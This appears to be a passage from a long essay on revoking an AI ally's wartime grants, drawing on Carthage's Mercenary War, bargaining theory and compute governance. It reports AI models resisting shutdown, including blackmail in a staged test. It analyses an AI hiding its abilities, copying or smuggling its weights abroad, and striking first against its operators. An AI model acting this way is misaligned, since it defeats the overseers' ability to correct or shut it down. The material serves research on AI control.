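The lack of a common language made things worse. The army included Iberians, Celts, Ligurians, Balearic islanders and part-Greeks, and its largest group was Libyan, from Carthage's own African territory. Hanno had to speak through their officers, some of whom misunderstood him, while others told their men the opposite of what he had said. Polybius observes that hiring soldiers of many nationalities makes it hard for them to plot together quickly, but just as hard to calm them once they are angry.

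More than 20,000 men then marched on Carthage and camped at Tunis, about a day's march from the city. *Mercenaries as Laborers*, a conference handout by Fenton that uses Hoyos's timeline, dates the soldiers' landing to summer 241 BC and the march to October.

### Paying late

Carthage now repeatedly sent senators to promise that it would meet every demand it could. It also sent out food and let the soldiers name the price. When Carthage agreed to the claims for pay, the soldiers asked for the value of the horses they had lost. Once it agreed to that too, they demanded payment for overdue grain rations, at the highest price grain had reached during the war.

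Polybius thought the soldiers' demands grew because they saw how frightened the Carthaginians were. Hanno had told the men at Sicca that the city was too poor to pay. Weeks later the city offered to pay in full, and the main change was the army's location. The men could conclude either that Hanno had lied or that Carthage could find money when it was scared enough, and both conclusions made it sensible to ask for more.

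Fenton's handout suggests reading the mutiny as a labour conflict and a strike, although its title puts this as a question. The mutineers' final demands, as the handout lists them, include wages, grain, the horses lost in battle, the bonuses promised by the generals, and guarantees of safety. Other historians have also treated soldiering as work. Daly's *War as Work* reviews five books on the subject, ranging from medieval Aragon to the twentieth-century Pacific.

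On this reading, the soldiers were asking for the rest of what they were already owed, not inventing new claims as their confidence grew. Devereaux notes that mercenaries brought their own equipment, so a cavalryman whose horse died in Carthage's service may well have lost his own property. If Polybius is right, North should worry that a late concession will encourage its AI ally to ask for more. If the labour reading is right, North should worry about offering a settlement that covers only part of what the ally thinks it is owed. The evidence isn't good enough to choose between the two readings, since nobody recorded the soldiers' own account. On either reading, Carthage would have spent less by paying each detachment in full as it landed.

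### When full payment was no longer enough

The soldiers refused to let Hamilcar settle the remaining disputes, because he had never come to see them and they blamed him for how Carthage had treated them. They accepted Gisco, who had looked after them in Sicily. He brought the money to Tunis and began paying the men one nationality at a time.

This might have worked, but two men had their own reasons to prevent a settlement. Spendius, a runaway Roman slave, feared that his master would come for him and that he would die under torture. Mathos, a Libyan, had helped lead the disturbances and expected Carthage to make an example of him.

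Mathos warned the other Libyans that once Carthage had paid the foreigners, they would go home and leave the Libyans to face its anger alone. Carthage would then punish them to terrify the rest of its African subjects. Paying the arrears would not remove this fear, because Carthage had no obvious way to credibly promise that it would leave the Libyans unharmed after the army dispersed. The guarantees of safety on Fenton's list suggest that the soldiers wanted such a promise.

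Gisco had not yet settled the claims for horses and grain, and the two leaders used this as a pretext. They held meetings at which the crowd stoned to death anyone else who tried to speak. According to Polybius, "Stone him" became the only phrase that every nationality understood. When the Libyans came to Gisco demanding their wages, he lost patience and told them to ask Mathos, their "general". They seized the money and put him in chains. Hoyos's timeline dates this to November 241 BC.

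An AI ally that runs only on North's machines is in the Libyans' position, because it can't get out of the victor's reach after it has received its reward, while an ally with a copy abroad is more like the Iberians, who could go home. Mathos and Spendius also show why a deal that suits most of an army can still fail. If the copies of an AI ally have different histories, a copy that had secretly created accounts might fear an audit far more than the others, and have good reason to wreck a settlement that the rest would accept.

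### The revolt and the killing of prisoners

Mathos sent messengers to the Libyan towns, and nearly all the towns joined him. During the war with Rome, Carthage had taken half the peasants' crops and doubled the taxes on the towns. Polybius writes that women gave their jewellery to the revolt and that about 70,000 Libyans took up arms. The rebels soon had enough money to pay the soldiers their arrears and still fund a long war. So the soldiers were paid by Carthage's own subjects, whose taxes and grain Carthage depended on.

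The alliance is less surprising in light of Devereaux's argument that most of Carthage's "mercenaries" were conscripts from these same subject communities, and that the Greek word Polybius used can mean either a mercenary or any soldier who earns a wage. The rebels minted coins with the name of the Libyans on them, which some historians take as a sign that the towns had in effect hired the army themselves. The coins are among the few pieces of evidence that don't depend on Polybius.

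Carthage's first commander, Hanno, did badly, so the city gave Hamilcar about 10,000 men and 70 elephants. He won two battles and took 4,000 prisoners in the second. He let them choose between joining his army and going free, and warned that he would punish anyone he captured again.

Hamilcar's mercy frightened the rebel leaders more than the defeats had, because their men now had a way out of the revolt. The leaders called a meeting and produced a letter, supposedly from allies in Sardinia, warning that some people in the camp were plotting to free Gisco. Spendius told the men that Hamilcar was being merciful only so that he could capture and punish them all. Autaritus, a Gaul whom many of the men could understand because he had learned Phoenician, proposed killing the prisoners. Some speakers asked the crowd at least not to torture Gisco, who had been kind to them, and the crowd stoned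 them to death. The rebels then cut off the hands of Gisco and about 700 others, broke their legs and threw them into a trench alive. They resolved to treat every later Carthaginian prisoner the same way.

After that, even rebels who had opposed the killings could not easily accept an amnesty, because Carthage was unlikely to ask who had voted for what. Polybius says the leaders intended this, and had earlier seized Gisco partly because a breach of good faith was the quickest way to start a war. This was an extreme version of the commitments Schelling describes, except that the leaders bound their followers as well as themselves. In response, Hamilcar had elephants trample his prisoners to death. Near the end of the war, the towns of Utica and Hippacritae, which had also massacred Carthaginians, held out after the rest of Africa had given in, because they saw no reason to expect mercy.

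An AI ally could make its return impossible with a much less violent act, such as publishing North's secrets while the two were still negotiating. North could hardly let the AI stay after that, and every copy of the AI would know this.

### What victory cost

Carthage won with a good deal of help. Naravas, a Numidian nobleman who admired Hamilcar, brought him 2,000 horsemen. Hiero, king of Syracuse, sent whatever Carthage asked for because he thought he was safer if Rome had a rival. Rome released its remaining Carthaginian prisoners and allowed its merchants to supply Carthage but not the rebels.

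Hamilcar eventually trapped a rebel army at a place called the Saw, where hunger drove the men to eat their prisoners and slaves. Ten envoys, including Spendius and Autaritus, came out to negotiate. They agreed with Hamilcar that Carthage could choose any ten men and that the rest could leave with one tunic each. Hamilcar then chose the ten envoys. The army, which knew nothing of the terms, thought Carthage had betrayed it and took up arms. Hamilcar's forces killed more than 40,000. Because the terms left the choice to Carthage, Hamilcar could seize the leaders without formally breaking his word.

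Mathos fought on until he lost a final battle, and the Carthaginians tortured him to death in a procession through their city. Polybius says the war lasted three years and four months.

By then Carthage had lost Sardinia. Its garrison there had copied the mutiny in Africa and killed the island's Carthaginians, then fled to Italy after quarrelling with the inhabitants. Rome had refused the mutineers' first invitation to take the island, but now it accepted. When Carthage prepared an expedition, Rome claimed to be the target and declared war. Carthage gave up Sardinia and paid a further 1,200 talents.

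Suppose Carthage owed its soldiers 1,200 talents and hoped to save 300 by talking them down by a quarter. If the attempt failed, it stood to lose the wages anyway, since the rebels seized Gisco's money, and it would also lose another 1,200 talents to Rome. On those figures, bargaining was worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below 20%. This calculation leaves out the loss of Sardinia and three years of war.

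But the mutiny may not be the only reason Carthage lost Sardinia. Maze (2022), in *Sardonic addendum*, calls Polybius's evidence on the crisis "slight and disingenuous" and argues that he played down Rome's own war aims. If Rome had wanted the island all along, it might have found another opportunity to take it. Even so, a weakened Carthage would have been an easier target, and a victorious faction that had exhausted itself fighting its AI ally would also have to watch its neighbours.

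### Did pay keep soldiers loyal?

Modern reconstructions say that Carthage paid the few soldiers still in Sicily up to date when the mutiny began, and that they went on to fight for it under Hanno. The garrison in Sardinia mutinied. This is weak evidence that prompt payment kept men loyal, because Polybius doesn't mention the paid soldiers from Sicily or the pay of the Sardinian garrison. He thinks the garrison was imitating Mathos and Spendius. A fresh force that Carthage sent to recover the island also changed sides and crucified its general.

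| Group | Pay | What it did | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last soldiers in Sicily | Up to date | Fought for Carthage | Modern reconstructions |
| Hanno's existing army in Africa | Not recorded | Mostly stayed loyal | Modern reconstructions |
| Libyans at Tunis | Still waiting | Seized Gisco | Polybius |
| Other nationalities at Tunis | Some paid late | Many joined the rebels | Polybius |
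| Garrison of Sardinia | Not recorded | Mutinied | Polybius |

The last soldiers in Sicily were also few, had not spent months at Sicca and had no large army to join, so they might have stayed loyal even if Carthage had owed them money. The men in the camp at Tunis are a slightly better comparison because they had shared the same grievances. The seizure began with the Libyans, who were still unpaid but also had the most to fear from Carthage afterwards.

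The case of Naravas suggests that allies don't always need their reward in advance. Hamilcar swore to give him his daughter in marriage if Naravas remained loyal, and Naravas served him for the rest of the war on that promise. Naravas already admired Hamilcar and could expect to deal with him for years. He could also have taken his cavalry home if he had changed his mind.

### How far to trust Polybius

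Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, and no Carthaginian history of the war survives. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Hoyos's *Truceless War* (2007), the conflict is known only in outline from Polybius and some fragments, so Hoyos also used every other ancient writer who alluded to it. The book's description at IndiePubs calls Polybius vivid but repeatedly unclear about geography, the rebel coalition and the order of events.

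Polybius also had a motive to present the soldiers' claims as greed. He says he is telling the story partly to show the dangers of employing mercenaries and the difference between "barbarians" and men brought up in a law-abiding society. Devereaux thinks Polybius rarely lies outright but bends words and facts to make Rome's citizen soldiers look better.

The speeches Polybius reports from the rebel camp deserve the most doubt. Carthage killed Spendius, Autaritus and Mathos, along with most of the men who had heard them, so it is hard to see who could have reliably told him how they reasoned. The larger events are better attested, since thousands of people on several sides saw the march on Tunis, the siege of Carthage and the loss of Sardinia. The evidence that the atrocities were deliberately meant to prevent surrender is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they happened.

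### How far the case applies to North

Carthage had lost its war with Rome and was paying an indemnity, whereas North would have won. A victor can usually meet its debts, and North's debt of 20 units is only a fifth of what victory is worth to it. But Carthage was not only short of money. It also expected its soldiers to settle for less, and a rich government could make the same mistake.

Carthage also withheld pay that the soldiers had never received. If North cancels the compute lease, it takes away something the AI ally already has and may be using to defend itself. The soldiers had to march on Carthage to get their money, while an ally that already holds its grants can wait for the victor to act. The case is therefore a better guide to the 20 units North promises on victory than to the lease. Carthage came closest to reclaiming a grant when it moved the army out of the city, and that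 went smoothly, perhaps because every man got a gold coin and expected to return.

The largest difference between Carthage's soldiers and an AI ally is that the AI can be copied. Gisco's plan relied on paying one group and sending it away before the next could talk to it. Copies of an AI ally could exchange messages as soon as they were running, as OpenAI's supposedly separate agents did in July 2026. They would also share a language, which would have made it easier for Mathos to organise them and for Gisco to explain himself to them.

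Carthage eventually ended the war by killing prisoners and starving armies, because the rebels could not replace the 40,000 men who died at the Saw. If those men had been copies of an AI system, one surviving file and enough hardware could have brought all of them back.

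## When would trying to revoke a grant start a new conflict?

An AI ally that already holds its grants only has to keep them, so a second war would probably begin when North tries to take them back. Suppose recovering the grants is worth 20 to North, on the scale where victory is worth 100. A failed attempt is worth −200, because the AI ally would fight back while it still ran North's supply lines. If the chance of failure is *f*, the attempt is worth 20(1 − *f*) − 200*f* on average, which is positive only if *f* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

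The attempt is worth 9 units if the chance of failure is 5%, but loses 13 if it is 15%. So if the chance is 5% this year and will be 15% next year, North should act now, even if the ally has shown no hostility. The chance can rise just because the ally becomes harder to remove, for instance if it keeps creating accounts while North's human planners retire.

The answer also depends on what North expects if it does nothing. If North would later lose 24 units by leaving the grants alone, perhaps because a stronger ally would demand more, trying to revoke them is worthwhile at any chance of failure below 20%. If North would lose nothing by leaving them alone, but would lose 400 units instead of 200 if the attempt failed, the limit is just under 5%. Nobody could estimate these figures well, so a frightened minister and a calm one could read the same audit and reach opposite decisions.

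### Why a growing ally can't promise restraint

After the war, North may be unable to rely on the AI ally's promise to be content with what it has, just as the ally couldn't rely on North's promise to reward it before the war.

The bargaining model of war that Goldstein applies to AIs comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where Fearon argues that a side growing stronger can't commit to keeping today's terms. As a result, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

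In Fearon's model, the rising side makes a demand every year, and the declining side either accepts it or fights. Suppose everything North and its ally dispute is worth 1 unit a year, and North values each year at 0.9 times the year before. All the years together are then worth 10 units to North. North would lose 5 units by fighting, whether or not it won, and the ally's chance of winning is 5% this year and 15% from next year on.

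If North fights now, it expects 95% of 10, minus 5, which is 4.5. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year, even if the ally concedes everything. From next year the ally will demand as much as it can without provoking a fight, which leaves North with only what fighting would then bring: 85% of 10, minus 5, or 3.5. Discounted to today, that is 3.15, so waiting is worth at most 4.15. North therefore fights, although it loses the equivalent of half of everything in dispute by doing so. If the ally could bind itself to leave North 95% of the stakes every year, North would get 9.5, and both sides would do better than by fighting.

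In general, North fights if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the ally's chances of winning now and later, *c* is North's cost of fighting, and δ is the weight North gives to next year. The decision depends heavily on how much the ally's chance rises. If it rose only from 5% to 6%, waiting would be worth 4.96 and North would keep the peace.

In this model North understands its ally's motives perfectly and doesn't expect it to attack. Fearon writes that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. He argues that the United States fought over Kuwait to stop Iraq gaining leverage through oil, since nobody expected Iraq to invade America. An AI ally could therefore sincerely want to avoid conflict and still give North a reason to start one. But Fearon is cautious about how often this fear causes war by itself. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing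 power, but he thinks that fear made war more likely only in combination with other causes.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) adds a reason to fight that applies even if the ally doesn't grow stronger. Guarding against a threat forever may take more resources than trying to remove it. Suppose North would have to spend 3 units a year on auditors and standby systems to keep its ally in check, for a discounted total of 30. If trying to remove the threat had a 5% chance of failure, for an average loss of 10, the attempt would be worth making even if the grants had no value to North.

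Powell also doubts that better information always helps. Before the Second World War, Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. A thorough audit of North's ally might reassure the cabinet or convince it that it has to fight.

### Why the AI ally might act first

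The ally can make the same calculation as North. If it sees that North gains by acting this year, it has little reason to wait.

Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later.

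Suppose North would win 95% of the time if it moved first, but only 70% if the ally did, because the ally would have copied itself abroad beforehand. Suppose also that a fight would do each side damage worth 10% of the stakes. North then won't settle for less than 85% of the stakes, and the ally won't settle for less than 20%. These add up to 105%, so any division would leave at least one side better off attacking. If the damage to each side were 15%, North would need 80% and the ally 15%, and they could agree. Peace is possible only if the advantage of moving first, here 25 percentage points, is smaller than the combined damage to the two sides.

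According to Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), Powell showed that this situation is equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power, because a side that doesn't strike lets the advantage pass to its opponent. Fearon thinks the extreme case is rare among states. Even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first didn't reason that war was inevitable regardless of how they settled their disputes.

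A decisive advantage from acting first may be less rare with software. An operator wins outright by cutting the power before the AI ally has copied itself, but may never win if it acts an hour too late.

But the ally can't be certain what North will do. Suppose the grants are worth 20 to it, and it has a 30% chance of keeping them if it moves first and 5% if North does. Ignoring its losses in a fight, moving first is worth 6, and waiting is worth 20 − 19*r*, where *r* is the chance that North will try to revoke them. Moving first is better for the ally only if *r* is above about 74%.

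### What human leverage consists of

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get enough to keep supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. Without these, it produces only a fraction θ of its full output. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. The model measures this damage as a fraction γ of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help.

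An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if the share they need is smaller than 1 − θ + γ, where θ is the share of its output the AI could produce alone and γ is the share people could destroy. In Mohseni's computations, people need a 20% share if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. An AI that could produce 70% of its output alone would give up as much as 30%, which is enough. One that could produce 90% alone would give up at most 10%, so people would also have to be able to destroy more than 10% of its output. If they can destroy 15% and the AI's output then grows tenfold, the same damage is only 1.5% of the new output, which is too little.

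People may not get a good bargain even when one is possible. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and that outcome can leave people worse off than if they had never met the AI.

Mohseni doesn't discuss wartime grants, but the model suggests that North gives up leverage by making them. The ally has almost no independence while it can run only in North's data centres. Giving it a copy of its weights makes it more independent. Giving it authority over logistics increases the harm it can do if it and North fall out, which weakens North's position in any later bargain.

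Leverage also belongs to particular people. By Mohseni's result on identical suppliers, three provincial governments that each rented machines to the ally would have no leverage unless they rented them out jointly. If the defence ministry owns the only suitable data centres, the towns that depend on the convoys get a share only if the ministry gives them one. Competition among several AI systems for people's help would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ.

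### When people halt an AI, and what it hides

Mohseni also asks when people would stop an AI from becoming more capable and independent. After a first period, they can halt its growth and keep the current terms, or let it grow and bargain again. They halt if the later bargain would leave them worse off. If they would halt at some level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at every higher level.

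Suppose people now get 60 units and the AI gets 40. Growth would raise the total to 200, but it would also strengthen the AI, which would then leave people only 50. People would therefore halt growth, and the extra 100 units would never exist. If the AI could bind itself in advance to leave them 70, both sides would gain. In the model, such a commitment prevents every wasteful halt. However, it must bind an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it, and whichever side has more leverage when it is made will shape its terms. Mohseni concludes that the commitment is most likely to work if it is made while people still have leverage. For North, that means before the copy of the weights leaves its control.

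Moderate alignment can make matters worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, an AI that cares somewhat about people gives them a better first bargain. They then have more to lose, so they halt more often than they would with an AI that doesn't care about them at all. The wasteful halts disappear only when the AI is almost perfectly aligned.

If people stop every AI that they find to be highly capable, a capable AI does better to look weak, whatever its goals. Suppose continuing to operate is worth 20 to the AI, and an evaluation has a 40% chance of exposing the pretence. The AI will hide its abilities if the drawbacks of hiding are worth less than its expected gain of 12. This result assumes that very capable AIs are fairly rare, since otherwise people would be suspicious of one that looked weak. Under this policy, concealment isn't evidence of bad intentions. If North discovered that its ally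 had understated its abilities, it might conclude that the ally was planning a betrayal, but a loyal ally that expected North to cut it off would have done the same.

These results depend on assumptions that Mohseni states but doesn't prove. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, bargain harder, lose less in a conflict relative to its output, and do people more harm in one. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, the AI's dependence on people may not end. Most of the results also treat humanity and AI as one party each. Mohseni compares every outcome with life before AI, but North would probably compare its position with losing the war, so it might happily accept a share that the model counts as a failure.

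### What could stop the two from agreeing

Unlike Mohseni, Goldstein asks whether people and AIs would reach a peaceful bargain at all. Both could be right to worry, because the two sides might fight a war neither wanted or avoid one on terms that leave people worse off.

Goldstein thinks the sides are unusually likely to disagree about who would win. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, and nobody has fought such a war before. Some leaders may not accept that an AI could be an opponent, and so might put their own chance of winning at 100%.

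On the earlier figures, if North thinks an attempt has a 5% chance of failure, the attempt is worth 9 units to it, so it would let the ally keep up to 11 of the 20 units to avoid the attempt. If the ally thinks it has a 40% chance of keeping everything, it will accept 8, and a deal is possible. If the ally puts its chance above 55%, it will want more than North will give.

Some bargains also change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is an off-switch. An AI that agrees to have one is weaker in every later negotiation, so a compromise is hard to find. North's demand that the ally hand back its logins raises the same problem.

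If fighting does start, it may be hard to limit. Human wars often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. AIs may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does, while a side that goes all out alone gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. Without an obvious stopping point, a dispute about one data centre could quickly spread to the railways.

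### Do AI systems resist being switched off?

The evidence comes from staged tests, which the philosopher David Thorstad reviews in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In one, published in 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

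The most comprehensive test Thorstad found is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. The researchers then tried clearer instructions:

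| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | not given | not given | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | not given | not given | 2% |

Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons not to conclude much more. The task involved no serious harm. The evidence came from one study of one task. Once the instructions were clear, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. And a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, or by telling them that a more capable system would replace them.

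That last result is the most encouraging for North, which would also be replacing its ally. But in Palisade Research's tests, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they learned they would never run again. The results might differ because of the wording, and neither set of tests involved a system that had bargained for anything.

Thorstad asks whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. North only needs to know whether an ally would resist losing its lease. The maths test resembles that situation in one respect, because an ally that runs logistics is always in the middle of a task. If it kept sending out convoys after the minister had ended its authority, it might be resisting, or it might think it was supposed to finish the job. An officer who mistook an attempt to finish the job for rebellion could start the conflict.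 A clear order that gives a reason would at least make the ally's response easier to interpret.

### How North and its ally could settle

Suppose the ally offers to return half of what it holds. North then gets 10 for certain, more than the 9 it expects from trying to revoke the grant with a 5% chance of failure. The ally keeps 10, but if it resisted, it would have only a 5% chance of keeping 20.

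North would then have no reason to go after the rest, because a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 200 average out to a loss of half a unit.

But this holds only if the returned half didn't help the ally defend what it kept. If the chance of failure falls to 4%, North gains 1.6 on average by trying to take the rest, and an ally that foresees this may refuse to return anything. Fearon describes the same difficulty between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. The Finns refused to give up some tiny islands, partly because they feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war.

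Fearon notes that this problem arises only if the smallest possible concession changes the odds abruptly. An ally can return compute a few machines at a time, with each side watching what the other does, but it can't return a master login in parts.

North, by contrast, worries that if the chance of failure rises to 15% next year, it could no longer credibly threaten to revoke anything, and the ally could ask for its half back. North should therefore ask first for the powers that make the ally harder to remove each year, such as the power to create accounts, even if they are worth little in themselves. A rising ally may have good reason to agree because, as Fearon points out, a growing state can avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its strength.

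An ally with limited goals would be easier to deal with. Mohseni's claim that people will eventually need near-perfect alignment applies only to AIs that can always use more resources. If North's ally wanted 5 units of compute to finish one calculation and had no use for the other 15, it would lose nothing by returning them. Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm people who care only about what they consume. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and even an AI with limited goals may not want them to change those goals.

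Mohseni calculates how much an AI with strong bargaining power must care about people before it accepts correction. The weight it gives to their wellbeing must be at least ρ*g*/(ρ*g* + *c*), where *g* is how far the AI achieves its own goal, *c* is how much people value control, and ρ is the chance that they would use that control to correct it. With *g* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.2, the required weight is 29% if the chance of correction is 10%, and 67% if it is 50%. The exact percentages depend on how one measures the two sides' payoffs, but under any measure, the better North becomes at correcting its ally, the more the ally has to care about North to allow it. The requirement doesn't rise as the AI becomes more capable.

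An ally might also want its lease and still give it up on request. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved under six assumptions that an agent which prefers what it expects from staying on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of interfering with the shutdown button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad compares such an agent with his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but whose preference changes when he asks it to drop them. He warns that existing methods for making AIs accept shutdown greatly reduce the AIs' performance, so a faction with even odds of losing a war might not want to use them.

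North could also try to reassure its ally. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a policy paper, considers how the United States might convince rivals that it wouldn't abuse a decisive lead in AI. It argues that this would be difficult if the rivals were already certain of abuse, but that if they were unsure, even partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. That reasoning is about states, but it fits the example in which the ally strikes first only if it puts the chance of revocation above 74%. North's ministers wouldn't have to persuade the ally that they would never try to revoke the grant, only that the chance was no higher than 74%.

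For disputes that do break out, Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a price list. Each side would announce in advance how it would respond to each kind of harm, for example by matching every human city to a particular cluster of computers. North and its ally could agree on smaller entries, such as 100 chips for each day a convoy is late without a good reason. The ally might dispute the reason, but North could respond without cutting off everything.

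## How could wartime grants be designed so that they stay revocable?

A price list would help North and its ally contain a dispute. North could avoid some disputes by making its grants in a form that is easy to withdraw. It would have to choose that form before the war or early in it, and most of the drawbacks would come during the fighting.

### Leases that lapse unless somebody renews them

An ordinary grant continues until North finds it and ends it. A grant with a fixed expiry date ends without any action by North unless the ally obtains a renewal. Careful auditors would still miss three of the 3,000 accounts on average, but those would close too if every account expired after 30 days unless an official renewed it by name.

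Short leases also protect North's bargaining position. Mohseni draws on biology, where an organism can keep a partner from exploiting it only while it can withhold something the partner needs. North can withhold renewal every week if it grants weekly leases, but a two-year lease removes that option until the term ends.

But South might cut the cable that carries the renewals, which would stop the machines and, with them, the convoys. If North sends a fresh seven-day lease every morning, it can lose contact for about six days without harm, but the ally could keep machines abroad running for up to a week after the victory. A 30-day lease would keep the machines running through a longer outage, but the ally could also use them for up to 30 days after the victory.

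The ally must also have no part in renewing its own grants. If it handles North's paperwork, it could renew them itself, or put the request among 400 others that an officer signs every Monday without reading closely.

### Emergency powers with expiry dates

Legislatures often put expiry dates on emergency powers, so there is a long record of how such clauses work when the people renewing them are busy or frightened. No AI system held any of these powers, so the record is evidence only about how the humans who grant them behave.

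In 1922, amid the violence that followed the partition of Ireland, Northern Ireland's new parliament passed the Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act, which the government used to imprison people without trial. The act was supposed to last a year, but parliament renewed it every year until 1928, then extended it for five years, and in 1933 removed the expiry date, although the worst of the violence had ended in 1922. It remained in force until 1973. The same party held a majority throughout and used the powers mostly against its opponents, so the people who voted for renewal rarely suffered from it.

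In the United States, one such power did lapse. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave investigators wider powers and set many of them to expire at the end of 2005. It later made most of them permanent but kept an expiry date on a few, which it extended for months or years at a time. One of these let the FBI demand business records with a secret court's approval. In 2013 leaked documents showed that the government had used this power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and members of both parties turned against it. It expired on 15 March 2020 because the House and the Senate had not agreed on changes, but the FBI could keep using it in investigations that had begun before that date.

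It took more than 18 years, a scandal and a requirement that two chambers agree. North could copy that requirement by having a second person sign, someone who would gain if the ally left, such as the head of the human planners. It could also limit the number of renewals. It should not copy the exception for open investigations, because an ally that runs logistics always has convoys on the road, so the exception would always apply.

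### Chips that stop without a licence

A lease on compute is useful only if the machine stops when the lease expires. North's operators can cut the power to machines on North's own premises. For machines abroad, North would need chips that stop by themselves, and researchers have proposed ways to make chips do this.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the signature as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance of computation. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but necessary job, such as addition. The allowance also resets to zero whenever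 the chip is switched on, and old licences can't be reused because each one matches only the number it was issued for.

Petrie chose a chip that stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. An escaped copy of North's ally could well be running on such a chip. Ten thousand of the blocks would use only about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100.

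The weak points are mostly outside the chip. Anyone who steals the secret key can issue unlimited licences, and an AI ally inside North's networks would be well placed to steal it. Destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently, which South would want to do. Petrie's remedies include backup keys in several places, a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign a licence, and licences that last for days, so that a courier can deliver new ones if the network fails.

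Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, but North's ally needs only 16. Unlocking even one by hand would take thousands of tiny, precise edits, so it would be easier for the ally to find 16 older chips without security blocks.

Those older chips could get licences through firmware, the low-level software built into them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this very unlikely to be secure against states, though security cameras might help where inspectors can visit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) agrees that enforcement in hardware is more robust but will take longer to develop. Other proposals differ in how a licence ends:

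- In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the authority revokes a time-limited licence by refusing to renew it, and can do so because of conduct that the chip itself can't detect.
- In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs more slowly. Slower chips might suit North better, since late convoys are better than none.

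Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches". It has since accepted tracking, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies where processors are. The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

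In the United States, the Chip Security Act would similarly direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In early December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

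The two tracking measures might shorten North's search for machines its ally had rented abroad, if the American government or Nvidia chose to share what it knew, but they would not switch off any chips.

### Keeping the weights at home

North could let its ally run only in North's data centres and never hand over the weights. The ally might still steal them, but if North limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, copying out the full file would take 97 days. The link could still carry more than 3,700 convoy orders a minute if each order takes up 2 kilobytes.

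The ally could hide the file in its ordinary messages, but if it used only a tenth of the link, the transfer would take 970 days, longer than the two-year war. At that rate, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the ally would take only a little over eight days to send at one byte per parameter, so North would also have to watch what its ally trains.

Keeping the weights at home also makes North's data centres more valuable targets. If South destroys the only site, North loses its ally. A second site prevents this but adds another place from which the ally could escape.

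### Substitutes, narrow orders and rehearsals

In September, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude, Pentagon official Emil Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake and that his "number one idea" was to have several, Vincent reports. North could apply this by having a second AI system dispatch perhaps a tenth of the convoys throughout the war. If that cut the cost of switching from 12 units to 3, the ally could charge at most 1 unit a year more than a competitor, instead of 4.

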